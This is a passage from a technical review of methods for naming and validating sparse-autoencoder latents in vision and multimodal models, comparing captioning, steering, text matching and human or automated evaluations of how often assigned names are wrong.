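Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, reran this pipeline on the first 5,000 latents and named 1,391 of them. They argue that black masks remove too much context. Their images came from a dataset of questions about pictures, so they also gave the describer each image's question and answer. This produced fewer names (602), of which 132 also matched a description based on the text that activated the latent.

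The comparison of the two sets of names used CLIP to rank each latent's own name against the names of other latents by similarity to the latent's images. Of the original pipeline's names, 15% ranked first and 31% ranked in the top five. Of the new names, 45% ranked first and 79% ranked in the top five.

These figures probably overstate the improvement, because it is easier for a name to rank first among 602 than among 1,391. If the percentages apply to all the names in each set, about 210 of the original names ranked first, compared with about 270 of the new ones. The added text may therefore have helped largely because it led to doubtful latents being left unnamed, which is useful, rather than because it improved the descriptions. The test also used the same images that were used to generate the names. On a coarser test from Zhang and colleagues, which sorts names into categories such as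 "object" and "color", the two pipelines scored about the same.

De Santis and colleagues give the describer, GPT-4.1, ten images that activate the latent and ten that don't. They choose five of the inactive images at random and five for their similarity to the active ones. In the invented "bridge" example, a flat girder bridge that doesn't activate the latent would rule out the name "bridge", but images chosen only at random would rarely include one.

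Even so, they treat a name as "only a hypothesis". They have GPT-4.1 mark whether each of up to 1,000 images contains the named concept, then train a new unit to predict those marks. The classifier uses this unit instead of the latent's activations. If the name describes the latent badly, the new unit will match the name rather than the latent. This makes the classifier's explanations more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct the latent's name.

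The prompt can also bias names toward a particular use. In *Concepts from Representations*, a multimodal model describes each top-activating image separately, listing features that help identify its class. A language model then summarizes the descriptions into concepts and rates each from 1 to 10 for the task, and the pipeline discards those with low ratings. In the bird species example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. If a latent responds to the water around ducks, this procedure would tend to discard the correct name and keep a wrong one.

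### Masks and overlays

A latent's activation on a patch can depend on the rest of the image. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on grass without them. A mask that shows only the active patches would hide the animals, so a describer would naturally call the neuron "grass". An overlay leaves the animals visible, but the describer may then call the neuron "animals". Neither name would predict the neuron's activations well.

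Masking also produces images unlike those multimodal models usually get. Lanza and colleagues found that black patches made CLIP's similarity scores less reliable, so they blurred the inactive patches instead when scoring names.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from overlays in a study of SAEs in the language part of multimodal models. GPT-4o-mini received up to five examples, each with an image and its text, and completed the sentence "this neuron activates for …". It then sorted further examples by whether they fit the description. The researchers scored the sorting with F1, which is 1 if there are no misses or false alarms and falls as either increases. A description about which way objects face had an F1 of 0.8. Adding overlays typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

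This is weaker evidence for overlays than the size of the gain suggests. Batra and colleagues call the results early and don't compare individual latents' scores with and without overlays. Their overlays show where the attention heads that contribute most to the latent attend, rather than the latent's own activations. GPT-4o-mini also had the overlays when it checked the descriptions, so some of the gain may come from easier checking instead of better descriptions. Writing descriptions with overlays and checking them without would separate these two effects. The non-matching examples were also random, which makes them easier to reject than the look-alikes De Santis and colleagues chose.

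### Naming a latent by steering

In a multimodal model, a language model takes the output of a vision encoder as input. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use this connection to name latents without any real-world images. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

To name latent $k$, they give the model a plain white image and add the latent's decoder direction $d_k$ to the encoder's vector $h_j$ at every patch $j$:

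$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_k$$

The number $\alpha$, chosen by trying values on 500 latents, sets the strength. The remaining layers of the encoder and the language model then run as usual, with a prompt to describe in one sentence the element that the image highlights. Because the image is blank, the description's content should come from the latent. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

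Like text matching, steering names a latent from its decoder direction, but it also works in the middle layers, where a direction can't be compared with word embeddings. The vision encoder's later layers process the added direction as they would any other content, and the language model has learned to put their output into words. Steering also doesn't use the latent's encoder weights, so the name may not match the images that activate the latent.

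When given a blank white image with no latent's direction added, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 described it correctly. The largest version, which has 27 billion parameters and wrote the names, described a stylized bird in flight. If a latent's direction had little effect, an invented description like this could end up as the latent's name.

To check that the descriptions depend on the latents, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with random directions of the same length. They had an image generator draw pictures from each description and computed how often these pictures activated the latent more than a random ImageNet picture did. On 1,000 latents, the real directions scored 0.69 and the random ones 0.44, where chance is 0.5, so the descriptions contain information about the latents.

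### Steering and captioning combined

Ferrando and colleagues compared steering with captioning the top five images. They also combined the two by giving the multimodal model the same five images and adding the latent's direction to the encoder's vectors for those images. The table shows the scores on the test with generated pictures.

| Vision encoder and layer | Steering | Captioning, masks | Captioning, overlays | Combined, masks | Combined, overlays |
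|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst in every row, and the combination beat captioning with either kind of marking. The combination may do better partly because the methods use different information. The top images depend on when the latent fires, and the added direction shows what the latent contributes.

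Another test compared a latent's active patches with the region that a segmentation model found for the description. All methods scored between 0.18 and 0.23, and random directions scored about 0.15, so this test barely separates them. Ferrando and colleagues write that the combination did best on every measure, but in Gemma 3's later layer, steering alone had the highest overlap, at 0.204 against 0.196.

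Steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. This suggests that some of its errors come from the language model rather than the directions, so a better model might reduce them. Captioning improved as the image collection grew, but only slowly beyond about 15,000 images. Adding the direction further raised the scores on generated pictures.

Comparing steering with captioning can also show which names to trust. When the two gave similar descriptions of a latent, the caption tended to score higher on most measures. Someone with thousands of names to check could start with the latents on which the methods disagree.

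For each latent, the researchers then selected the best description from the three methods and required minimum scores for overlap and for activation on the generated pictures. About 5,000 of the 7,690 latents that were ever active met both minimums. About a third had no acceptable description, even though the minimum overlap of 0.2 was not far above the average for random directions.

Steering produced some names for low-level properties instead of objects. One latent's name described blurred backgrounds that create a sense of depth, and another's described converging lines. Earlier work had found features like these only in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. Ferrando and colleagues call their finding anecdotal, but a describer given whole photographs could easily miss such properties.

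### The object in front gets the name

A typical error in captioning is what Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. For example, one latent's top-activating images show birds in flowering trees. Captioning produced the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", steering produced a description of a dense cluster of thin branches with berries, and combining the two methods produced "Flowering tree branch". If the latent responds to branches, the caption describes the most noticeable thing in the images instead of the part that activates the latent.

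To see how common this is, the researchers took the 300 latents for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. They used Gemma 3 to sort the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other", then counted the cases in which the description from steering was sorted into "background" and one from another method into "animal".

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning, masks | 23 of 300 | 19 of 300 |
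| Captioning, overlays | 125 of 300 | 125 of 300 |
| Combined, masks | 12 of 300 | 13 of 300 |
| Combined, overlays | 116 of 300 | 117 of 300 |

The paper reports 47.7% for captioning with overlays on Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%. Steering has a count of zero because of how the researchers defined the error, so the count isn't evidence that steering avoids it. They picked latents on which the methods disagreed, so the error is probably less common among all latents.

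Masks prevent most of these errors by hiding the animal, yet overlays did better on the generated pictures. A likely reason is that a picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" also contains a branch, so a latent for branches fires on it and the wrong name passes. A test that only checks whether the latent fires on pictures matching its name can miss this error, because the describer and the image generator both tend to put birds on branches. Pictures of birds on open water would expose the mistake, since the latent would not fire on them.

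### What the top images leave out

A few top-activating images can't show the full range of what a latent responds to. If a latent is active on 1% of 50,000 images, the five with the strongest activations make up only 1% of its 500 active images. Given only the top images from the "bridge" example, even a perfect describer would have chosen "arch bridge".

Similar-looking images that don't activate the latent help rule out names that are too broad, but they don't reveal weaker activations that the name misses. CLIP-Dissect can take moderately activating images into account because it uses the whole collection. A captioning pipeline could also include some of these images, but the concept may be hard to recognize in them.

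Small samples are a particular problem for polysemantic latents. Suppose 80% of a latent's strongly activating images show dog faces and 20% show cupcakes. If a pipeline picks five of these at random, it has about a one in three chance of drawing no cupcakes. Even if one appears, Ferrando and colleagues prompt for a single description that covers all the images, and they favor a more general interpretation. That encourages a vague name such as "round objects with dark spots", which would fit many images that don't activate the latent.

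The image collection also limits which names are possible. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, using a vocabulary of 20,000 words. With ImageNet photographs, the names had an average similarity of 0.53 to the true class names. With images from CIFAR-100, which has far fewer kinds of object, the similarity fell to 0.37. It rose to 0.97 when they used ImageNet photographs and replaced the vocabulary with the class names themselves. A poor name can therefore result from the images or the vocabulary even when the neuron has a clear meaning.

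Testing a name on new images from the same collection may not reveal that it is too narrow. If a collection contains bridges but no arcades, vaults or church doorways, a latent for arches will seem to respond only to arch bridges. The name "arch bridge" will then pass a test on unseen images from that collection but fail on images of arcades.

### Cost and access

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in the kind of name they give.

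| Method | Names come from | Requirements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Decoder direction | A dictionary in CLIP's shared space, a vocabulary | Word or phrase from a list |
| CLIP-Dissect | Activations | An image collection, CLIP, a vocabulary | Word or phrase from a list |
| Captioning | Activations | An image collection, a multimodal model | Free text |
| Steering | Decoder direction | A multimodal model that contains the vision encoder | Free text |
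| Combined | Both | An image collection and the same multimodal model | Free text |

Text matching takes the least compute because it only compares vectors that already exist. CLIP-Dissect has to run two models over the image collection, but after that it needs little more than simple arithmetic for each latent. Captioning also requires a call to a large multimodal model for every latent. Lanza and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two H100 GPUs to name 5,000 latents, about 4% of those in their SAE, including the time to record activations and score the names.

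Ferrando and colleagues estimate the computation for one pass through a model as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces into which the model divides text and images. A captioning call with five images uses about five times as many image tokens as a steering call with one. Captioning also requires one pass over the whole image collection, which they say accounts for most of the total when the collection is large. However, they use the parameter count of the entire multimodal model for this step, although only the vision encoder has to run. In Gemma 3, the encoder has 400 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for the full model. In practice, the calls to the language model may therefore take more computation than the pass over the images.

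Checking the names adds to the cost. De Santis and colleagues send images to GPT-4.1 in grids of 25, so marking 1,000 images takes 40 calls per concept. To keep this affordable, they use SAEs with at most four times as many latents as the embedding has entries.

A hospital that wanted to name the latents of its own skin-lesion classifier couldn't use text matching, and it couldn't use steering without first training a language model to read the classifier's output. Captioning would work, but the hospital would have to send patients' photographs to an outside company if it used a commercial describer such as GPT-4.1. It could avoid that by running an open model such as LLaVA on its own computers.

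## How often do people find the assigned word wrong?

Researchers can check a name by showing people the images that activate a latent and asking whether the word fits. Rao and colleagues did this for 15 of their 8,192 latents, and the names generally scored well. A 2025 replication was less favorable. The original sample was far too small to estimate an error rate for the whole dictionary.

### The original survey

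Rao and colleagues sorted the latents of their ResNet-50 dictionary by alignment score, split them into three ranges, and drew five at random from each.

| Alignment range | Latents in the range | Latents rated | Latents that each rated one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 5 | 400 |
| Middle | 4,192 | 5 | 838 |
| Low | 2,000 | 5 | 400 |

For comparison they added nine of CLIP's own neurons, the entries of its 1,024-number image embedding, with names from CLIP-Dissect and the same vocabulary. They again drew equal numbers from a high, a middle and a low range, this time sorted by CLIP-Dissect's score. (The published sizes of these ranges, 250, 724 and 250, add up to 1,224, so the middle one probably had 524.)

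The 22 respondents, recruited internally, saw the 24 units in random order. For each unit, they saw its name and a grid of twelve images, made up of the four that activated it most from each of ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), that the images shared a concept a person could recognize, and that the name described that concept accurately.

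Rao and colleagues present the ratings in charts. For both latents and neurons, consistency was lower in the low range than in the high range. Latents scored higher than neurons for both the consistency of their images and the accuracy of their names. The researchers call the difference in consistency significant but don't describe a statistical test. They take the poor ratings in the low range, which holds about a quarter of the dictionary, as a sign that some latents don't correspond to any concept people can recognize.

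Some latents had consistent images but an inaccurate name. Rao and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may lack the right word, since it's finite and contains only single words. Their experiment with the two "bridges" latents shows that this happens. The ratings can't show how often, because a hub or an ambiguous word would produce the same result. To find out, someone could ask respondents what they would have called each latent, add those phrases to the vocabulary, and see whether the matching rule selects them. If it still selects the old word, the vocabulary wasn't the cause.

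The comparison with CLIP's neurons can't show which naming method is better either. The latents are a different kind of unit from the neurons and were also named differently, so their accuracy scores could be higher because they are easier to name.

### What counts as a wrong name

Respondents who found no common concept could answer "not applicable" to the question about the name. In a practice example at the start of the survey, the name was "specified" and the images had nothing obvious in common. Rao and colleagues explained that such a unit would likely get a low rating for consistency and "not applicable" for the name.

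Allowing "not applicable" as an answer makes wrong names harder to count, though it's sensible for a survey. The matching rule gives every latent a name, so a user may well come across "specified" in an explanation. That word is a mislabel because it wouldn't help anyone predict which images activate the latent. If 16 of the 22 respondents answer "not applicable" for a latent and the other six rate its name 4, the average rating is 4, even though most people found nothing for the name to describe.

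Respondents also saw the name next to the images, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Someone who reads "window" above twelve photographs will look for windows, and many photographs of rooms and streets contain one. The same person might have described the images as "buildings" if the survey had asked for a description first.

### What five latents can settle

Suppose that all five names from the high range were right. If a share $p$ of the names in that range is wrong, the chance of drawing five right ones is

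$$(1 - p)^5$$

This is 5% when $p$ is 0.45, so a 45% share of wrong names, or about 900 of the 2,000 latents, would only just be ruled out at the usual 95% level. The table gives the corresponding limits for other results, each calculated separately at 95%.

| Wrong names among five | Lowest plausible share in the range | Highest plausible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45% |
| 1 | 1% | 66% |
| 2 | 8% | 81% |
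| 3 | 19% | 92% |

Comparisons between ranges are also weak. If respondents had judged every name simply right or wrong, five right names in the high range and two in the low range would not be a significant difference (p = 0.17 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The split would have to be five against one for p to fall just below 0.05. Average ratings carry more information than right-or-wrong judgments and might reveal a smaller difference. The neurons show the same downward trend, which makes the link between alignment and consistency somewhat more believable, but there are only three neurons per range.

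Recruiting more respondents would hardly help. The 22 respondents could give 330 consistency ratings for the 15 latents, but ratings of the same latent tend to agree, because everyone is looking at the same twelve images. A standard formula for the number of independent ratings that $n$ latents with $m$ ratings each are worth is

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same latent. The 330 ratings would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones if $\rho$ were 0.5, and to 15, one for each latent, if people agreed perfectly.

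An estimate for the whole dictionary would also have to weight the ranges by their size. One wrong name among the five middle latents would add about 10 percentage points to the estimated share of wrong names, while one in the high or low range would add about 5.

A useful estimate of how often names are wrong doesn't require an especially large sample. If people found no wrong names among 29 randomly chosen latents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 10%. With still no wrong names, the limit would fall to 5% at 59 latents and 1% at 299. Oikarinen and Weng's check of CLIP-Dissect covered 500 neurons, enough to estimate the rate to within about four points, leaving aside differences between raters.

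At one minute per latent, a person could estimate the rate of wrong names from 59 latents in about an hour, but finding all the wrong names among the 8,192 latents would take about 137 hours. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids most of this work by keeping only the latents a given task needs, which leaves a few dozen names for people to check by hand. They can also notice when a classifier relies on a correctly named latent for a bad reason, such as a background that happens to appear with the class. The other names in the dictionary remain unchecked, so this approach suits someone building one classifier better than someone studying everything CLIP represents.

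### The replication

In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the main findings of Rao and colleagues. They conclude in their abstract that the core ideas are reproducible, "but not to the extent presented in the original work". Many of the active latents appeared not to match their assigned names, which they take to indicate that the classifier's explanations aren't faithful, meaning they don't correctly describe what the classifier bases its decisions on.

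This need not contradict the original survey. Rao and colleagues gave every latent in a range the same chance of selection, however often it fired, but a reader of explanations mostly sees the names of latents that fire often. Suppose 10% of a dictionary's names are wrong, and those latents fire ten times as often as the others. Just over half of the active latents in a typical image would then have wrong names. A random sample of latents could therefore give a very different error rate from a sample of active ones, and the active ones are closer to what a user of the classifier encounters.

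Byrman and colleagues also propose fixing this by fine-tuning the SAE so that its directions lie closer to words. They report that the fine-tuned model's concepts were more interpretable in a user study, by a statistically significant margin, but that the model's accuracy fell slightly.

Statistical significance means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the fine-tuning had no effect. A significant improvement can still be small and leave many names wrong. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many different latents people rated, because a test that treats ratings of the same latent as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

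### Does pulling a direction toward a word correct its name?

The simplest way to raise an alignment score is to rotate the latent's decoder direction toward the nearest word. This can't correct a wrong name, because the same word remains the nearest throughout the rotation. The latent also still fires on the same images if the encoder is unchanged.

Fine-tuning can do more if it also changes the encoder. When a decoder direction moves, the latent becomes useful for reconstructing different images, and training adjusts the encoder so that the latent fires on them. In an invented example, embeddings have two entries, one for suspension bridges and one for street scenes in Lisbon. A latent for suspension bridges has the direction (0.96, 0.28). The vocabulary has no word for bridges, so the latent is named "lisbon", whose text embedding is (0.60, 0.80). Fine-tuning then moves the direction to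 (0.80, 0.60).

With a sparsity penalty of λ = 1 and no other latents, the best activation for an image is the dot product of its embedding and the direction, minus 0.5, or zero if the result is negative. The table shows the activations for a bridge in another city, at (1, 0), and a Lisbon tram, at (0, 1).

| | Before | Only the decoder changes | The encoder changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score for "lisbon" | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
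| Activation on the bridge | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Activation on the tram | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, the score rises but the name is as wrong as before. In the last column, the latent has started to fire on trams, so "lisbon" is a slightly better name. But the fine-tuning achieved this by changing the latent to fit the word, and the dictionary has lost part of its latent for suspension bridges. Adding "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary would have corrected the name without changing the latent.

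Byrman and colleagues' results suggest, indirectly, that fine-tuning changed the decoder and also made the latents respond somewhat differently. If only the decoder directions had moved toward their nearest words, the names, the top-activating images and the activations that the classifier uses would have stayed the same. People would then have had no new reason to prefer the fine-tuned version, and the classifier's accuracy wouldn't have fallen, except by chance when it was retrained.

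Training a latent toward its assigned word may be a real improvement when the word was already nearly right. A latent that responds mostly to bridges and a little to harbors might become a purer bridge latent. People would then find its images more consistent and its name more accurate. For a classifier whose explanations people have to read, a small loss of accuracy could be acceptable. The change is harder to justify for research into what CLIP has learned, because the more strongly training pulls latents toward a vocabulary, the more the dictionary reflects the choice of words.

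The modality gap is another reason for caution. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) discusses the same kind of matching for a model that puts audio and text in one space, and warns that a latent whose direction lies close to a word may not be active on music that contains the concept. One reason is that an SAE for several kinds of input can learn separate latents for each. If CLIP's images and texts behave similarly, pulling a direction all the way to a text embedding could move it away from the images it's supposed to describe.

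Fine-tuning of this kind also makes the alignment score a less useful check. An ordinary SAE is trained without the words, so a high score is some evidence that the latent and the word belong together. Once training rewards the score directly, the score can rise for wrong names as well as right ones. More names would then pass a cutoff such as Zaigrajew and colleagues' 0.42, but that wouldn't show that the names had improved.

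A survey could test whether fine-tuning changes a latent to fit its assigned name or only raises its alignment score. People would describe the latent's images before and after fine-tuning, without seeing the name. The latent has changed to fit the name if the descriptions move closer to it, but not if they stay the same while the score rises.

### Asking people for a name first

In a later study, Wittenmayer and colleagues asked annotators to write a one- or two-word label for each latent. They compared these labels with the assigned names using SBERT, a language model that gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The assigned names were significantly closer to the annotators' labels than random names were, and the margin was larger than for the other methods tested.

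If annotators write their labels without seeing the assigned name, it can't influence what they notice in the images. But a wrong name can still be closer to their labels than a random name is. If the annotator writes "bridge" and the assigned name is "lisbon", the two will probably be more similar than "bridge" and a random word, because Lisbon has well-known bridges. The result therefore shows that the names carry information about the images, but not that they are right. An average similarity also doesn't give the share of wrong names unless someone sets a threshold for how similar a name must be to count as right.

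The names in this study came from an improved matching rule, which adjusts each latent's direction for the broader latents above it in a hierarchy. According to Wittenmayer and colleagues, the plain rule that Rao and colleagues used works well for the broadest group of latents in their hierarchical SAE but fails for the more specific groups. If that holds elsewhere, a single error rate for a dictionary would hide a large difference between its general and specific latents. A survey would need to sample both, as well as sampling by alignment score.

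### Images that the surveys don't show

The original survey showed respondents only top-activating images, so it couldn't reveal misses or false alarms among the other images.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) examines neurons in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. An automated method had named these neurons, one of them "cross walk", using about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. An earlier statistical analysis had found that such neurons do fire on images that fit their names, but also tend to fire on many images that don't. A grid of the images that activate such a neuron most strongly could easily make its name look correct. SAE latents may well be more selective than these neurons.

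A survey could test for this by showing a mix of twelve images that activate the latent strongly, weakly or not at all, instead of the twelve strongest. Some of the images that don't activate the latent would fit its name. Respondents would use only the name to guess which images activate the latent. For the "bridge" latent that responds to arches, they would wrongly choose the flat girder bridges and leave out the church doorways.

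## Do the names hold up on unseen images and annotated concepts?

People can rate only a few dozen latents in an hour, and those surveyed saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly. Automated tests cover more latents and more kinds of image. In some, a model predicts a latent's activations from its description alone. Others generate pictures from the name or compare the latent with people's labels for images.

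### Predicting activations from a description

In simulation, a language model reads a description of a latent and predicts how strongly the latent responds to new inputs. Researchers developed the method for language models, where the inputs are already text. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision by captioning small parts of each image. For each latent, they followed these steps:

1. Take the ten images with the highest average activation, divide each into a 4 × 4 grid, and have the multimodal model LLaVA caption every square.
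2. Give the language model Gemma the captions and activations for five of these images, and ask what the strongly activating squares have in common.
3. Give Gemma its own description and the captions of the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation of all 160 squares on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

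Chiaburu and colleagues ran this test on up to 200 latents in each of 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image set. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. At 0.43, the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation in a latent's activations. The table groups these averages by SAE type. One type, matching pursuit, selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the embedding, and repeats this 100 times.

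| SAE type | Latents active on a typical patch | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Mean of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The ReLU and top-k dictionaries were unusually dense. Each had 12,288 latents, and even the top-k SAEs had about 2,460 of them active on every patch. It would be surprising if most of those had a clear meaning. The matching pursuit results are a better guide to sparse dictionaries. All these SAEs were trained on patches, so the scores may not apply to dictionaries trained on one embedding per image, such as Rao and colleagues' dictionary.

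Errors in the captions also lower the score. The captioner is given one square at a time, so a latent for animals huddling together might get captions that mention only fur. The captions do carry some information, because shuffling them among the squares reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01 in the one combination tested. In the same combination, using the newest Gemma models, the score rose from 0.20 with 2 billion parameters to 0.33 with 4 billion, but was still 0.33 with 26 billion. A larger language model therefore seems unlikely to fix the low scores, and the most likely causes are the captions and the latents themselves.

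For that combination, Chiaburu and colleagues also applied the procedure directly to the vision model's neurons, without an SAE. The average was 0.28, so the SAE's 0.35 is a modest improvement.

A high score doesn't mean a description is complete. Gemma described one latent as responding to green vegetation, and Gemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations. Yet among the squares Gemma used to write the description, one captioned as blue sky with white clouds had an activation of 6, while a square of grass had 5. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so predictions that were all twice the true values would still get a perfect score. For this latent, Gemma predicted 8 or 9 for several squares where the true activation was 5.

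To test whether the score agrees with human judgment, the researchers asked people to do the same task with the images instead of captions. Sixteen participants gave usable answers for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the agreement could be anywhere from slight to strong. Both latents were also easy, with Gemma scoring 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, far above the averages in the table. The survey therefore shows little about how people and Gemma would compare on an obscure latent.

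On the evidence so far, measures that are easier to compute can't replace this test. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the simulation scores with reconstruction quality, sparsity, the overlap between decoder directions and several other measures. None correlated strongly with the simulation scores, not even the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are to one another and was designed to assess interpretability directly.

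### Is the latent or the description at fault?

A low simulation score can mean that the description is bad or that the latent has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate the two by leaving out the description. In their test, which they apply to language models, an evaluator sees five pieces of text, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

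Human evaluators found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 latents. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. A language model's accuracy on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so models can do much of the evaluation. The human evaluators were the researchers, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets per latent on average.

The same test would work with images. If people could pick out the intruder but couldn't predict activations from the assigned name, the problem would be the name. If they couldn't find the intruder either, a better name would probably not help. Paulo and Belrose also argue that a latent can be interpretable without a short description, because a person may recognize what the examples share but struggle to put it into words. A naming method would fail on such a latent even though the latent is coherent.

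However, the result depends on how hard the intruder is to spot. If four photographs show bridges and the fifth shows a cat, the intruder is obvious, and the test cannot distinguish a latent that fires on all arches from one that fires only on bridges.

### Yes-or-no questions about held-out images

A multimodal model can process images directly, so it doesn't need captions. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write a short name for each latent from images that activate it and images that don't. GPT-4.1 then classifies up to 200 other images, half of which activate the latent, by whether the named concept is present. The name scores higher the more closely these classifications match the latent's activity.

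The tests used computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue from head and neck cancers, and satellite images. The main score is an F1 averaged over active and inactive images, and guessing gives about 50%. With the best settings, the average over all latents was 67.2% for faces, 68.4% for tissue and 69.6% for satellite images.

The recall figures also appear to be averages over active and inactive images, since some of them, such as 98.5%, can't be a share of 100 active images. On a balanced set, this average equals the share of images judged correctly, which was 69% for faces and tissue and 71% for satellite images. About 30% of the judgments were therefore wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

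Scores for individual names vary widely around the averages. The name "Eyeglasses" predicted its latent's activity almost perfectly, at 98%, while "Old Wooden Interior Background" scored 43%. The second name is much too narrow. Its precision of 76% and recall of 55% are what would result if GPT-4.1 found the concept in about 10 of 100 active images and in none of the inactive ones. Of 511 face latents, 230 had a name that scored above 75% from at least one of two naming procedures.

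The table shows the F1 scores of the worst and best options tested for each choice in the naming procedure. Meissen and colleagues varied one choice at a time, so the gains from different choices can't be added together.

| Choice | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example images, from 1 to 24 | 48.2 to 60.9 | 64.3 to 68.1 | 63.4 to 69.7 |
| Arrangement of the images in the prompt | 56.1 to 59.9 | 65.8 to 69.6 | 69.4 to 71.1 |
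| Range of activations to draw examples from | 59.3 to 65.0 | 63.5 to 69.9 | 64.5 to 71.2 |
| Choice of inactive images | 58.6 to 67.2 | 60.5 to 68.4 | 61.7 to 69.6 |

Naming a latent from its top-activating images can produce a worse name than using images from a wider range of activations. On tissue and satellite images, the very strongest examples gave scores about six points lower. Meissen and colleagues explain that these examples are often outliers. For instance, a latent for pale staining may fire most strongly on an empty slide, and a describer who sees mostly empty slides will name the latent after them. On the faces, which come from a controlled generator with few outliers, stronger examples gave better names.

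The best inactive images also depended on the dataset. For faces, using generated pairs of images that differed only in how strongly the latent was active raised the score to 67.2%, from 65.9% with random inactive images. The same technique lowered the score by eight points on tissue images and by more than four on satellite images. This may be because a generator can remove a hat from a face, but it's unclear what should replace the water in a satellite image of open water.

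Prompts with inactive images chosen to resemble the active ones led to lower-scoring names than prompts with random images on all three datasets. However, the names were scored on a random sample of inactive images, in which look-alikes would be rare. A name that distinguishes arches from flat girder bridges, for example, scores hardly any better on a test set with no girder bridges. The result therefore may not count against De Santis and colleagues, who include look-alikes in their prompts to rule out names that are too broad.

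### Rediscovering concepts that are already known

For the face images, the researchers could also check names against known answers, because the generator records what it puts in each picture. They used these records to train a linear classifier for each of 14 attributes, such as "beard" and "sunglasses". They then treated each classifier's output like a latent's activation and asked GPT-4.1 to name it. The true names averaged 88.2%, while GPT-4.1's names averaged 85.2% with random inactive images and 87.5% with generated pairs.

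The true names didn't reach 100% because the classifiers make mistakes, and GPT-4.1 may misjudge some images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that their pipeline rediscovers known concepts and that the score measures the quality of names faithfully. Most of the names they print fit, such as "Baldness" for "bald". But the classifier for "red lipstick" was named "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for "dark hair" was named "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The first name gives the wrong color, and the second leaves the color out. On average, the pipeline's names still scored only three points below the true names.

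The paper's appendix explains how this can happen. Suppose a latent tracks its true concept with an F1 of $\phi$, and that a share $c$ of the images with the true concept also fit a wrong name, and vice versa. If the latent's errors are unrelated to the overlap between the two concepts, the wrong name scores approximately

$$F_1 \approx c\,\phi$$

Suppose a latent tracks headphones with an F1 of 0.95. If 90% of the people with headphones in the dataset wear a headset with a microphone, and 90% of the headsets are labeled as headphones, the name "headset with microphone" scores about 0.86. A correct name for a less reliable latent could score the same. More images from the same collection wouldn't show whether the name is wrong or the latent is less reliable, because the two concepts would still appear together. The test needs images that separate them, such as people wearing headphones without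 a microphone.

These results cover 14 visible attributes of aligned, computer-generated faces, each detected by a trained classifier. SAE latents on the same faces scored about 20 points lower. So a naming procedure that works on known concepts can still leave many latents in a real dictionary poorly named.

### Pictures generated from the name

Image generators let researchers test a name without finding suitable photographs. *CoSy* generates images from the name and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One of its scores, an AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image does. A score of 0.5 means the name is no better than chance.

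Ferrando and colleagues' test with generated pictures is of this kind. Its averages of 0.66 to 0.91 mean that a generated picture scored lower than a random photograph in 9% to 34% of comparisons.

Testing a latent on images generated from its name should catch some errors that an alignment score misses. If a latent fires on the printed word "goose" and text matching names it "goose", a generated picture of a goose won't activate it unless the generator also adds a caption. But pictures generated from "lisbon" may well include the city's suspension bridge, so a latent for suspension bridges could pass the test while wrongly named "lisbon".

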